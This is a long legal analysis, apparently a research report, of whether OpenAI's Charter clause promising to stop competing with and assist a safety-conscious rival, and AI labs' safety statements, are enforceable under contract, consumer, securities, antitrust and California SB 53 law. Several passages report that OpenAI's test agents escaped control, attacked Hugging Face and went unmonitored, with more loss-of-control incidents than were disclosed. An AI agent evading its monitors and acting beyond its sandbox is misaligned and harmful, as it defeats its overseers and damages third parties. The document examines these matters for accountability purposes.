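**An employee** who joined because of the Charter could use the twelve former employees' account to show that OpenAI expected its statements to influence recruits. But much of that account is about nonprofit control, which the Charter does not promise and which the Foundation has kept. The employee would have to show that they relied on the stop-and-assist clause in particular, and that they suffered a loss as a result. A researcher who turned down a better-paid job at Google may have lost salary but gained OpenAI shares worth far more. Markov told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. This makes him a more credible witness, but his equity also shows how hard it would be for employees to prove financial harm. Courts rarely compensate people for years spent on work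 they now regret.

**A donor** has a simpler loss to prove, which is the gift itself. If a lab's fundraisers quoted the clause to a donor who then gave $1 million, the donor could ask for the money back without proving that the lab ever held it in trust. The donor would still have to show that the clause, rather than general enthusiasm for the mission, prompted the gift. American courts sometimes enforce pledges of money to charities without proof of reliance, but that rule only helps charities collect from donors. Musk's contract claims offer little guidance, because the judge dismissed one early and Musk dropped the other before trial.

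Of the four, **an investor** probably has the best legal position, because Delaware law is most favorable to promises a corporation makes to its stockholders. But investors would rarely have a loss to claim if OpenAI kept competing, and one who invested for the sake of safety would have to explain why the investment agreement did not include the specific promise.

**A rival lab** could suffer the clearest harm. Suppose it showed OpenAI its unpublished research to prove that it was careful and close to AGI, expecting OpenAI to stop competing, and OpenAI used the research to catch up. The lab would have given its main competitor something valuable because of a promise meant for projects like its own. But it would have difficulty showing that its reliance was reasonable. Chandler wondered why sophisticated investors had accepted a mere policy, and a judge would surely ask why a leading AI company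 had handed over its secrets without a signed contract. The lab would have a much better answer if OpenAI's chief executive had personally assured it that the clause applied. If it had only shared safety research years earlier, as many labs do, it could hardly attribute that decision to the clause.

### Who would be liable and what a court could order

All four would be suing the corporation. A person who signs a contract on a corporation's behalf is not normally a party to it, and neither are directors who vote for it. In *UniSuper*, the investors sued the directors personally only for breach of fiduciary duty, and the court dismissed that claim because they had not alleged self-interest, carelessness or bad faith. Directors can be liable for promises they make in their own names, and Musk brought his contract claims against Altman as well as OpenAI.

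Suing directors for causing the corporation to break its contract would also be difficult. Under a California rule that Gonzalez Rogers applied to OpenAI's for-profit entities, an agent can't be liable for interfering with its own principal's contract. Directors acting for a nonprofit could make the same argument. The nonprofit would therefore pay any damages from money meant for its mission.

Damages for promissory estoppel often cover only what the plaintiff lost by relying on the promise, such as the donor's $1 million. A rival lab would probably prefer an injunction ordering OpenAI to stop. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) explains that a Delaware court issues an injunction only if money could not fairly compensate the plaintiff and the order would not do more harm than it prevents. The court may count harm to the public and to innocent third parties.

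The rival could easily meet the first condition, because nobody can reliably put a price on losing a race to AGI. The second would be harder to meet, because an order to stop competing could disrupt OpenAI's customers and business partners, and OpenAI would argue that humanity was better off with two leading labs. The investors in *UniSuper* wanted a much simpler order, which News Corporation could have obeyed by withdrawing its poison pill. A judge who found that OpenAI had broken its promise might order it to negotiate, but is very unlikely to supervise one AI company while it helps another.

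### Drafting a pledge that a court could enforce

A lab that wants to be bound can avoid most of these problems. O'Keefe, Cihon and their coauthors designed a contract in which an AI company agrees to donate part of its profits if they ever reach a "windfall", defined as roughly 1% of the world's total economic output. They worked at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and received some of their funding from OpenAI.

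The size of the donation depends on a formula. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same idea, proposed that a company donate nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything higher. In its example, a company earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion. The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion and $464 billion on the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of $488.12 billion. A judge could tell from the formula what the company had promised, even if accountants disagreed about its profits.

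The table adapts their design to a promise to step aside for another lab.

| Weakness of a public pledge | Solution in the Windfall Clause | Equivalent for a promise to step aside |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular receives the promise | The organization that will distribute the money is a party to the contract | Another lab or an independent safety body signs |
| Nobody gives anything for it | The distributor could help the company publicize its donations | Two labs make the same promise to each other |
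| The trigger is vague | Profits as a share of world output | A named panel decides, using agreed tests |
| The lab may not have meant to be bound | Small payments begin before profits reach the windfall level | The labs start sharing specified safety research now |
| The lab could move the work to an affiliate | The contract binds the parent and counts its subsidiaries' profits | Both the nonprofit and its for-profit company sign |
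| Enforcement is expensive | The company pays the distributor's legal fees, in a court chosen in advance | The same |

The small early payments serve a similar purpose to the smoke ball company's £1,000 deposit, and they also test whether the arrangement works. A promise to step aside is harder to express as a sum of money. The contract could set an amount that the lab must pay if it keeps competing after the panel's decision, but courts enforce such terms only if the amount is a reasonable estimate of the harm rather than a punishment.

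Nonprofits could also appoint what the law professor Geoffrey Manne calls "contract plaintiffs". A nonprofit would use its certificate of incorporation to give an outside organization the right to monitor its managers and sue them if they failed to advance the nonprofit's purposes. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest this for a fund that distributes windfall profits, because attorneys general have weak incentives to police charities. An AI lab could do the same and give its contract plaintiff a dated list of commitments to enforce.

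The lab's lawyers would probably insist on a "fiduciary out", a term that lets directors break the contract if their duties require it. Chandler pointed out that News Corporation could have asked for one, or reserved the right to rescind its policy, but that disclosing either might have lost it the investors' votes. For a nonprofit, a broad fiduciary out would be almost as weak as no contract, since directors who wanted to keep racing could say that humanity needed them to. A narrower version could let directors break the contract only if an independent panel agreed with them.

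Judges also assess a board's decision by what the directors knew when they made it, so a commitment to give up a lot is easier to defend if its trigger looked unlikely at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare this to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which earned him over $5.3 billion before tax but were reasonable pay for the head of a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year. By the same reasoning, a lab should sign a promise to step aside before it knows which lab will be ahead. When the time came, its directors might still argue that performing the contract would violate their duties. O'Keefe and colleagues expect Delaware courts to uphold a promise that was reasonable when the board made it, but they were writing about donations, and a judge might be more cautious about a decision that could affect everyone's safety.

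The AI safety researcher Jan Leike, who later worked at OpenAI, raised a more practical objection in *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause* (2020), arguing that a company earning $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause for that year alone. A lab on the verge of AGI would have a similar incentive to escape a promise to step aside. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the other party an ownership stake in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in court, but they concede that a contract alone probably can't stop a company determined to break it.

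## Public safety statements under consumer, securities and AI safety law

A lab can be liable for a false or misleading public statement even if it has made no contract. Consumer and securities law prohibit misleading statements themselves, so nobody has to prove that the directors owed a duty to do what the statement said. Since January 2026, California has also required the largest AI developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

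### Deception and puffery

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Leaving out an important fact can also be deceptive. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead.

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it as fact, and deception law doesn't cover it. "We care about safety" is usually puffery, because nobody could prove it false. But "We will test every model before release" is a promise the company either keeps or breaks, and a hospital might choose one model over another because of it.

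Labs publish both kinds of statement. In an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that only models scoring "high" or below after safeguards "can continue to be developed". An investigator could check the company's records to see whether it followed that rule.

A company takes a legal risk when it makes a promise with no plan to keep it, or leaves a promise published after dropping it. Breaking a promise is not automatically deceptive, since a company can change its mind.

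| Statement | What could make it deceptive |
|---|---|
| "We care about safety" | Probably nothing |
| OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity (the Charter) | Very little, because it describes no particular practice |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival and assist it (the Charter) | Proof that OpenAI had privately decided not to |
| Only models scoring "high" or below can continue to be developed | Work on a higher-scoring model while OpenAI still presented the rule as current |
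| "We will test every model before release" | A release without tests while the company was still making the claim |

The closest precedents concern privacy policies. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users that they could keep information private while repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its future conduct, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC could treat a lab's safety policy the same way.

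The Charter isn't an advertisement, and OpenAI had no commercial product when it published it. That matters less in California since *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), when the state's supreme court held that Nike's press releases and letters about its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech. Nike was describing its own operations to potential customers. OpenAI now has customers too, so the same reasoning could apply to its descriptions of how it tests models. It would be harder to apply to the stop-and-assist clause, because few people choose a chatbot for what its maker would do to help a competitor. But customers who sued would at least avoid the problem that defeated Musk's false advertising claim, since they didn't help write the statement.

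### The FTC's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic

The FTC served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page critical of OpenAI. These demands work like subpoenas, and the agency can issue them before accusing anyone of wrongdoing. The FTC asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

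If this inquiry led to a deception case, the public statement would be the violation, and the FTC would compare what a company told customers with its incident records. In an unfairness case, the FTC would have to prove that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It wouldn't need to prove that any statement was false, but a lab's published warnings could still be evidence that it foresaw the injury.

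The FTC's power over nonprofits is limited. The FTC Act covers corporations that operate for their own profit or their members' profit. This clearly includes Anthropic and OpenAI PBC, but the Act's coverage of the OpenAI Foundation is doubtful, and a purely charitable lab such as Ai2 would probably fall outside it. The agency also usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order, as it did with Facebook, and can seek penalties if the company violates that order.

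### Two lawsuits under California's unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law applies more widely, prohibiting unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be "fraudulent" under the law if it is likely to deceive the public. In November 2026, two groups of plaintiffs sued OpenAI under this law within four days of each other and used the company's public statements in opposite ways.

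Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed first. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX's AI companies, OpenAI PBC and the OpenAI Foundation as defendants. One of the lawyers is Tyler Whitmer of Not For Private Gain. The complaint quotes the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future will go "really, really badly", and cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

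The nonprofits treat these warnings as true. They write that the defendants "are not wrong" and use the warnings as evidence that the danger is real and that the companies know about it. On this theory, the alleged wrongdoing is continuing to build the technology.

The theory faces two difficulties. First, a private plaintiff can sue under this law only if it lost money or property because of the practice. Under *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), an organization can meet that requirement by showing that it diverted resources to respond to the practice, but spending on the lawsuit itself does not count. Second, the nonprofits must persuade a judge that a forecast of catastrophe shows an unfair practice today. If they succeed, other companies will have a reason to publish fewer warnings.

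California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The assurances themselves are part of the alleged wrong. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, which would help show that the assurances were misleading. A second claim, for public nuisance, concerns the danger of the testing and doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone.

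Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. That gap would matter most if OpenAI had led readers to believe its public list was complete.

OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singled out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

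Much will depend on the exact words of OpenAI's assurances. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had stressed the importance of monitoring its internal models and later admitted that some monitors had not run on the tests behind the attack. But a company can call monitoring important without claiming to monitor every test. Bonta needs evidence either that OpenAI made a specific claim of that kind or that reasonable readers understood it to be making one.

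*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants restitution, $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, and a court order changing OpenAI's practices. Such penalties can grow very large because a court may count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, at $1,250 per violation, for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

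Bonta also supervises charities, but he brought this case under consumer and nuisance law, so he does not have to prove what OpenAI's mission requires or what its memorandum with his office means. He named the nonprofit itself as a defendant.

### Securities law

Investors have stronger protection than consumers. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable for a material false statement or misleading omission in its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, even if it made an honest mistake. Its directors are personally liable too, unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care. Companies therefore describe their promises cautiously in these documents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity"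 in its 2026 filing. The risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators on its own, but would take the other steps it calls "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry did. Investors would struggle to show that such a conditional promise was false, because a company can hardly break a promise that depends on what its competitors do.

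OpenAI will face the same choices if it sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. If the prospectus presented the stop-and-assist clause as a current commitment, OpenAI PBC's directors would be personally answerable to investors for that description. If the prospectus left the clause out, investors could complain that the company hadn't warned them it might stop competing.

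### How far companies kept their voluntary commitments

Laws against deception don't require a company to promise anything, or to publish enough for outsiders to check its promises. The commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 had the same gap. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined all 16 companies that signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company scored a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had met the indicator.

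The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after OpenAI, came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers in a trained model that a thief would need to copy it. They averaged 17% on that commitment, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with good security might keep the details secret, and most of the commitments did not require it to publish evidence. The study also has no comparison group of companies under a legal duty, so it can't show how much difference a statute would have made. It does show that the public often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended more precise commitments, tailored to each kind of company, with published evidence of compliance.

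### How SB 53 makes a safety policy binding

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires such evidence from the largest developers and adds penalties. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets out most of the process:

1. **Coverage.** The main duties apply to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The developer and its affiliates must also have had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law makes no exception for nonprofits, but few of them are that large.
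2. **The framework.** The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets danger thresholds, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of using its own models internally.
3. **Reports on new models.** When it releases a new frontier model, the developer must publish summaries of the risk assessments it made under the framework, and their results.
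4. **Changes.** The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
5. **Honesty.** The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
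6. **Penalties.** Breaking its own framework can cost a developer up to $1 million per violation, as Not For Private Gain notes. The Attorney General enforces the penalty, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm.

A risk is "catastrophic" if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

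The words "comply with" make a developer's policy binding even though nobody bargained for it. The investors in *UniSuper* could get that effect only by proving a contract. The protection is incomplete, though, because the developer decides what the policy contains and can change it before explaining the change. A developer that worries about penalties also has a reason to promise less.

A lab could make a promise like the stop-and-assist clause enforceable by writing it into its SB 53 framework. The law's honesty rule might apply to the Charter even if the clause is not in the framework, since OpenAI presented the clause as a precaution against a dangerous race. OpenAI would reply that the rule concerns risks from its own models, while the clause concerns a rival's project.

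OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its proposals included independent audits, which would make it easier to check whether a developer was following its own framework.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI had its own safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, long before California's SB 53 took effect. The policy, last revised in April 2025, sets out how the company decides when a model is safe to develop and release. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI (2026) said that the older framework remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

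| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks | Meeting legal requirements in California and the EU |
| Harm it addresses | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Model reaches "critical" capability | OpenAI stops developing it further | No equivalent commitment to stop |
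| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them to evaluate models and test safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered in some cases |
| SB 53 penalty for not following it | Probably none | Up to $1 million per violation |

Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. That is fair for the commitments to stop development and use outside experts, which are weaker. But the newer framework covers a wider range of harms. It applies to much smaller disasters, and two of its four risk categories are harmful manipulation and loss of control.

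The limited coverage of internal models is a serious weakness, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models during OpenAI's tests. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

An attorney general might argue that OpenAI must comply with both documents. OpenAI says they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit the statute's definition of a framework. OpenAI would answer that it clearly designated only one. The honesty rule is a safer basis for a claim about the Preparedness Framework, because it covers any misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

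The voluntary framework has affected OpenAI's behavior. In August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, it paused a significant number of training and testing jobs until it could secure them. It had planned to update the framework with suitable safeguards before any model became that capable, but it designated Astra as critical without doing so. By then it had restarted its largest training run, with safeguards that Not For Private Gain described as improvised.

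### The Midas Project's complaint

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the accusation concerns the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Frontier Governance Framework rates risk in tiers from one to three, but OpenAI published no tier for any of these models in any category. It did publish assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, including a "critical" cyber rating for Astra, but the Midas Project objected that this framework does not assess loss of control.

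OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the newer framework explains how its existing practices align with specific legal requirements.

OpenAI has a reasonable defense on the tiers because it wrote in the framework that it uses them "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory. SB 53 requires summaries of the assessments and their results, but it doesn't mention tiers.

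OpenAI's position is weaker if it never assessed loss of control. In the same framework, it describes estimating the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks as its current practice. If it made such an estimate for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary. If it made none, it may have broken the framework, and its statement that it makes these estimates could be misleading. The complaint is less convincing on harmful manipulation, because OpenAI wrote that it was still developing an approach and that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand.

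### From the company's duty to the directors

SB 53 puts its duties on the developer, so a penalty would fall on the company rather than its directors. But directors have their own duty of loyalty to the company. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, a coal company whose mine had exploded and killed 29 people, the Delaware Court of Chancery said that directors can't be loyal to a corporation while knowingly causing it to seek profit by breaking the law. Such conduct is a form of bad faith, and the business judgment rule doesn't protect it.

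This gives a published pledge a way to bind directors that the Charter lacks. If a board decides in good faith that breaking the Charter serves humanity, a court will probably defer to it. But the board can't knowingly break SB 53 because it believes that doing so would benefit humanity or the company. Nor can it choose to accept a $1 million penalty in order to release a profitable model early.

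Directors must also try to find out whether the company is obeying the law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a stockholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, after contaminated products killed three people. The complaint alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety, the company's most important legal risk. OpenAI's directors have a safety committee, so a plaintiff would more likely have to prove that they ignored specific warnings.

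The Midas Project's complaint is such a warning, though it doesn't prove a violation. Directors who asked their lawyers about it and received a careful opinion that OpenAI was complying would be well protected from liability, even if a court later disagreed. They would be at serious risk of liability if the lawyers had told them that a release would break the framework and they had allowed it anyway.

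The claim would normally be against the directors of OpenAI PBC, which develops the models, and its stockholders could bring it on the company's behalf. The Foundation's directors could be liable to the attorney general if they knew of the violations and chose not to use their power over the PBC. Two of the Foundation's directors don't also sit on the PBC's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*: Zico Kolter and, since September 9, 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. They could investigate a complaint without judging their own decisions as PBC directors.

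Directors who find a framework too strict can lawfully change it before the company departs from it. They would have to publish their reasons within 30 days, and the Foundation's directors would still have to believe that the weaker version served the mission.

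## A test case: a rival lab comes close to AGI

Suppose that a rival lab with a published safety mission seems more likely than not to build AGI within two years. OpenAI's directors have seen the forecast, but both labs keep competing. The rival has no contract with OpenAI, and nobody at OpenAI has conceded that the rival is value-aligned or safety-conscious. The first dispute would be over whether the stop-and-assist clause applies.

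### Whether the clause applies

OpenAI would make the first judgment, because the Charter doesn't assign it to anyone else. An attorney general could challenge that judgment with outside forecasts, but a judge would probably ask whether the directors reached their view honestly and on good information, rather than choose between two predictions. A board that ignored its own researchers' estimate of 70% would have a much weaker defense than one whose researchers had put the chance at 40%.

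The Charter's example of a trigger is a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which also leaves out OpenAI's own chances. If the rival has a 60% chance of building AGI in that time and OpenAI has an 80% chance, the rival passes the test even though OpenAI will probably get there first. The directors could then argue that the rival hasn't come close to AGI "before we do". They might well be in a position to argue this, since Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to Not For Private Gain.

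OpenAI could go further and argue that it has already built AGI, so no rival can be first and the clause can never apply. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) reported that Brockman personally thought "we're there", but that OpenAI wasn't officially calling the model AGI.

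That argument would be hard to win. Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and his personal view isn't a decision of the board. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) linked the claim to the Charter's definition, under which AGI must outperform people at most economically valuable work. Much of that work is physical, but OpenAI promoted Astra largely for its skill at using computers. Declaring AGI would also have a drawback for OpenAI, because the Charter's promise to use any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit would then clearly apply.

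When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He was referring to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. For years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, but that provision appears to have ended on April 27, 2026 (Willison, 2026). But AGI is still a legal term at OpenAI because the nonprofit's purpose clause uses it.

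The directors would have more room to argue about whether the rival is safety-conscious. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) sets his essay beside remarks from Anthropic, the most obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving the company, wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said it was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

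A third Anthropic researcher raised a doubt that bears more directly on the clause. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) credits the company's leaders with sincere motives, but was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for decisions that might make Anthropic fall behind. If Anthropic would not slow down for safety once it had the lead, OpenAI's help could speed up the last stage of development without making it safer.

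These are good reasons for caution, but they don't show that Anthropic fails the test. The Charter requires a project to be safety-conscious, which is less than having solved alignment. A lab whose staff admit in public that they have no plan may be more conscious of the danger than one whose staff keep quiet. Pachocki's criticism also covers OpenAI, and OpenAI gave the risk of unprepared labs racing each other as its reason for the clause. OpenAI would also find it awkward to call its main competitors careless after saying in September that it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind (*OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, Claims Journal, 2026).

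"Value-aligned" is even vaguer. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI, and OpenAI then signed its own deal with the Department of War (Desmarais 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). The two companies evidently disagreed about something important, and a judge would be very reluctant to decide which was closer to benefiting all of humanity.

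Anthropic therefore has a reasonable claim to qualify, but OpenAI's directors could honestly conclude that it doesn't, and a court would probably accept that conclusion.

### The proposal of November 2026

OpenAI has hardly commented on the clause this year, but on November 30 its leaders Altman and Brockman proposed a different way to restrain the race, through shared limits on superintelligence. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two favor measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

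Unlike the Charter's clause, the proposed limits would apply whoever was ahead, and no lab would have to help a competitor. But Altman and Brockman didn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

In a lawsuit over the clause, both sides could quote the proposal. Directors who think two leading labs are safer than one could cite OpenAI's statement that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". An attorney general could cite its statement that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. OpenAI also said that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", so its directors could hardly claim that a company in their position can't stop. But a temporary pause to fix OpenAI's own safeguards is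 a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the race to another lab.

### Who could sue, and for what

The table assumes that the rival arguably qualifies and that OpenAI has neither repealed the clause nor said whether it still stands by it.

| Claimant | Best claim | Main obstacle | Realistic remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General | The Foundation's directors neglected the charitable mission; the California MOU supports the claim | Judges defer to informed directors without conflicts, and a promise to "use" the Charter's principles may not include stepping aside | A settlement in which directors without conflicts review the decision and report to the state |
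| Delaware's attorney general | The same breach of duty, and failure to keep the commitments behind the state's non-objection | A Delaware judge may find the purpose clause clear and disregard the Charter | New conditions, or an order to reconsider the decision |
| A dissenting Foundation director | The other directors were conflicted or didn't inform themselves | Losing a vote isn't a legal wrong, so the director must show harm to the mission | Access to corporate records and a new vote |
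| A donor | OpenAI accepted a gift on the written condition that it follow the clause | Few donors are likely to have such terms, and a trust covers only the property given | Return or redirection of the gift |
| An employee | Promissory estoppel, based on a personal assurance about the clause | Proving reliance on this promise and a financial loss | Modest damages, if any |
| The rival lab | Promissory estoppel, if OpenAI's leaders said the clause applied and the lab then shared its research | The promise lacks essential terms, and relying on it without a signed contract may be unreasonable | Payment for what the lab gave up, but no order to help it |
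| A member of the public | As a paying customer, a deception claim if OpenAI secretly dropped the clause but left it online | The customer must have lost money because of the statement | A corrected statement, or a complaint to an attorney general |

The attorneys general have the best chance of holding the directors to the clause because they can sue without having suffered a loss or been promised anything themselves. They can also get results without winning in court. They could demand the board's forecasts and minutes, which would show whether the directors had considered the clause, and OpenAI might agree to a formal review rather than let a judge examine those records in public.

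A dissenting director is in a better position than most outsiders would expect. Delaware law lets directors inspect corporate records for purposes related to their role, so before deciding whether to sue, a dissenter could find out what the others knew. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, could object without having to defend a vote as PBC directors. But the board has 11 members, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, so those two can't win a vote alone, and a lawsuit by either of them would take months, during which the race would continue.

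Employees may be more useful as witnesses than as plaintiffs. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who assess or manage serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. A researcher who knew that OpenAI's internal forecast contradicted its public statements could give an attorney general the evidence that every other claimant lacks.

Stockholders of OpenAI PBC could sue too, although few would want to. 80,000 Hours notes that a group holding at least 2% of the shares could argue that the PBC's directors put profit ahead of safety, and that such a suit has a better chance now that the safety rule is in the PBC's certificate. A 2% stake in OpenAI is worth billions of dollars. If the company goes public, a stake of $2 million, which a charity or a group of worried investors could afford, will be enough. The Foundation owns far more than 2%, but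 it wouldn't need to sue because it can replace the PBC's directors.

### Whether complying would break antitrust law

OpenAI might answer all these claimants by arguing that the clause would require it to break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, such as price-fixing, are illegal "per se", so courts condemn them without hearing a justification.

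In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that an agreement among AI labs to pause development could be illegal per se, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. He doubts a safety defense would succeed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition serves the public. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient about AI, since the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders.

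He was writing about a pause in which several labs stop together. Under the Charter, one lab stops and another carries on, which resembles the arrangement in *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990). Two companies had competed in Georgia to sell courses for the bar exam, until one agreed to leave the state in return for a share of the other's revenue. The price of a course rose from $150 to more than $400, and the Supreme Court held that the agreement was unlawful on its face. OpenAI wouldn't get a share of the rival's revenue for withdrawing, and its motive would be safety. But the rival's customers would still have lost a major alternative, and courts rarely uphold an agreement that is illegal per se because the parties had good motives.

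However, Section 1 applies only to agreements, and Felstead concludes that a lab that pauses by its own choice raises little concern. OpenAI could therefore carry out the first half of the clause lawfully by deciding on its own to stop. The legal risk begins with the "case-by-case agreements" in which OpenAI planned to settle the details. A signed contract with a clear trigger, outside checks and a penalty for breach would solve most of the problems that make the Charter hard to enforce. But as Felstead points out about pauses, those same features would prove that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were.

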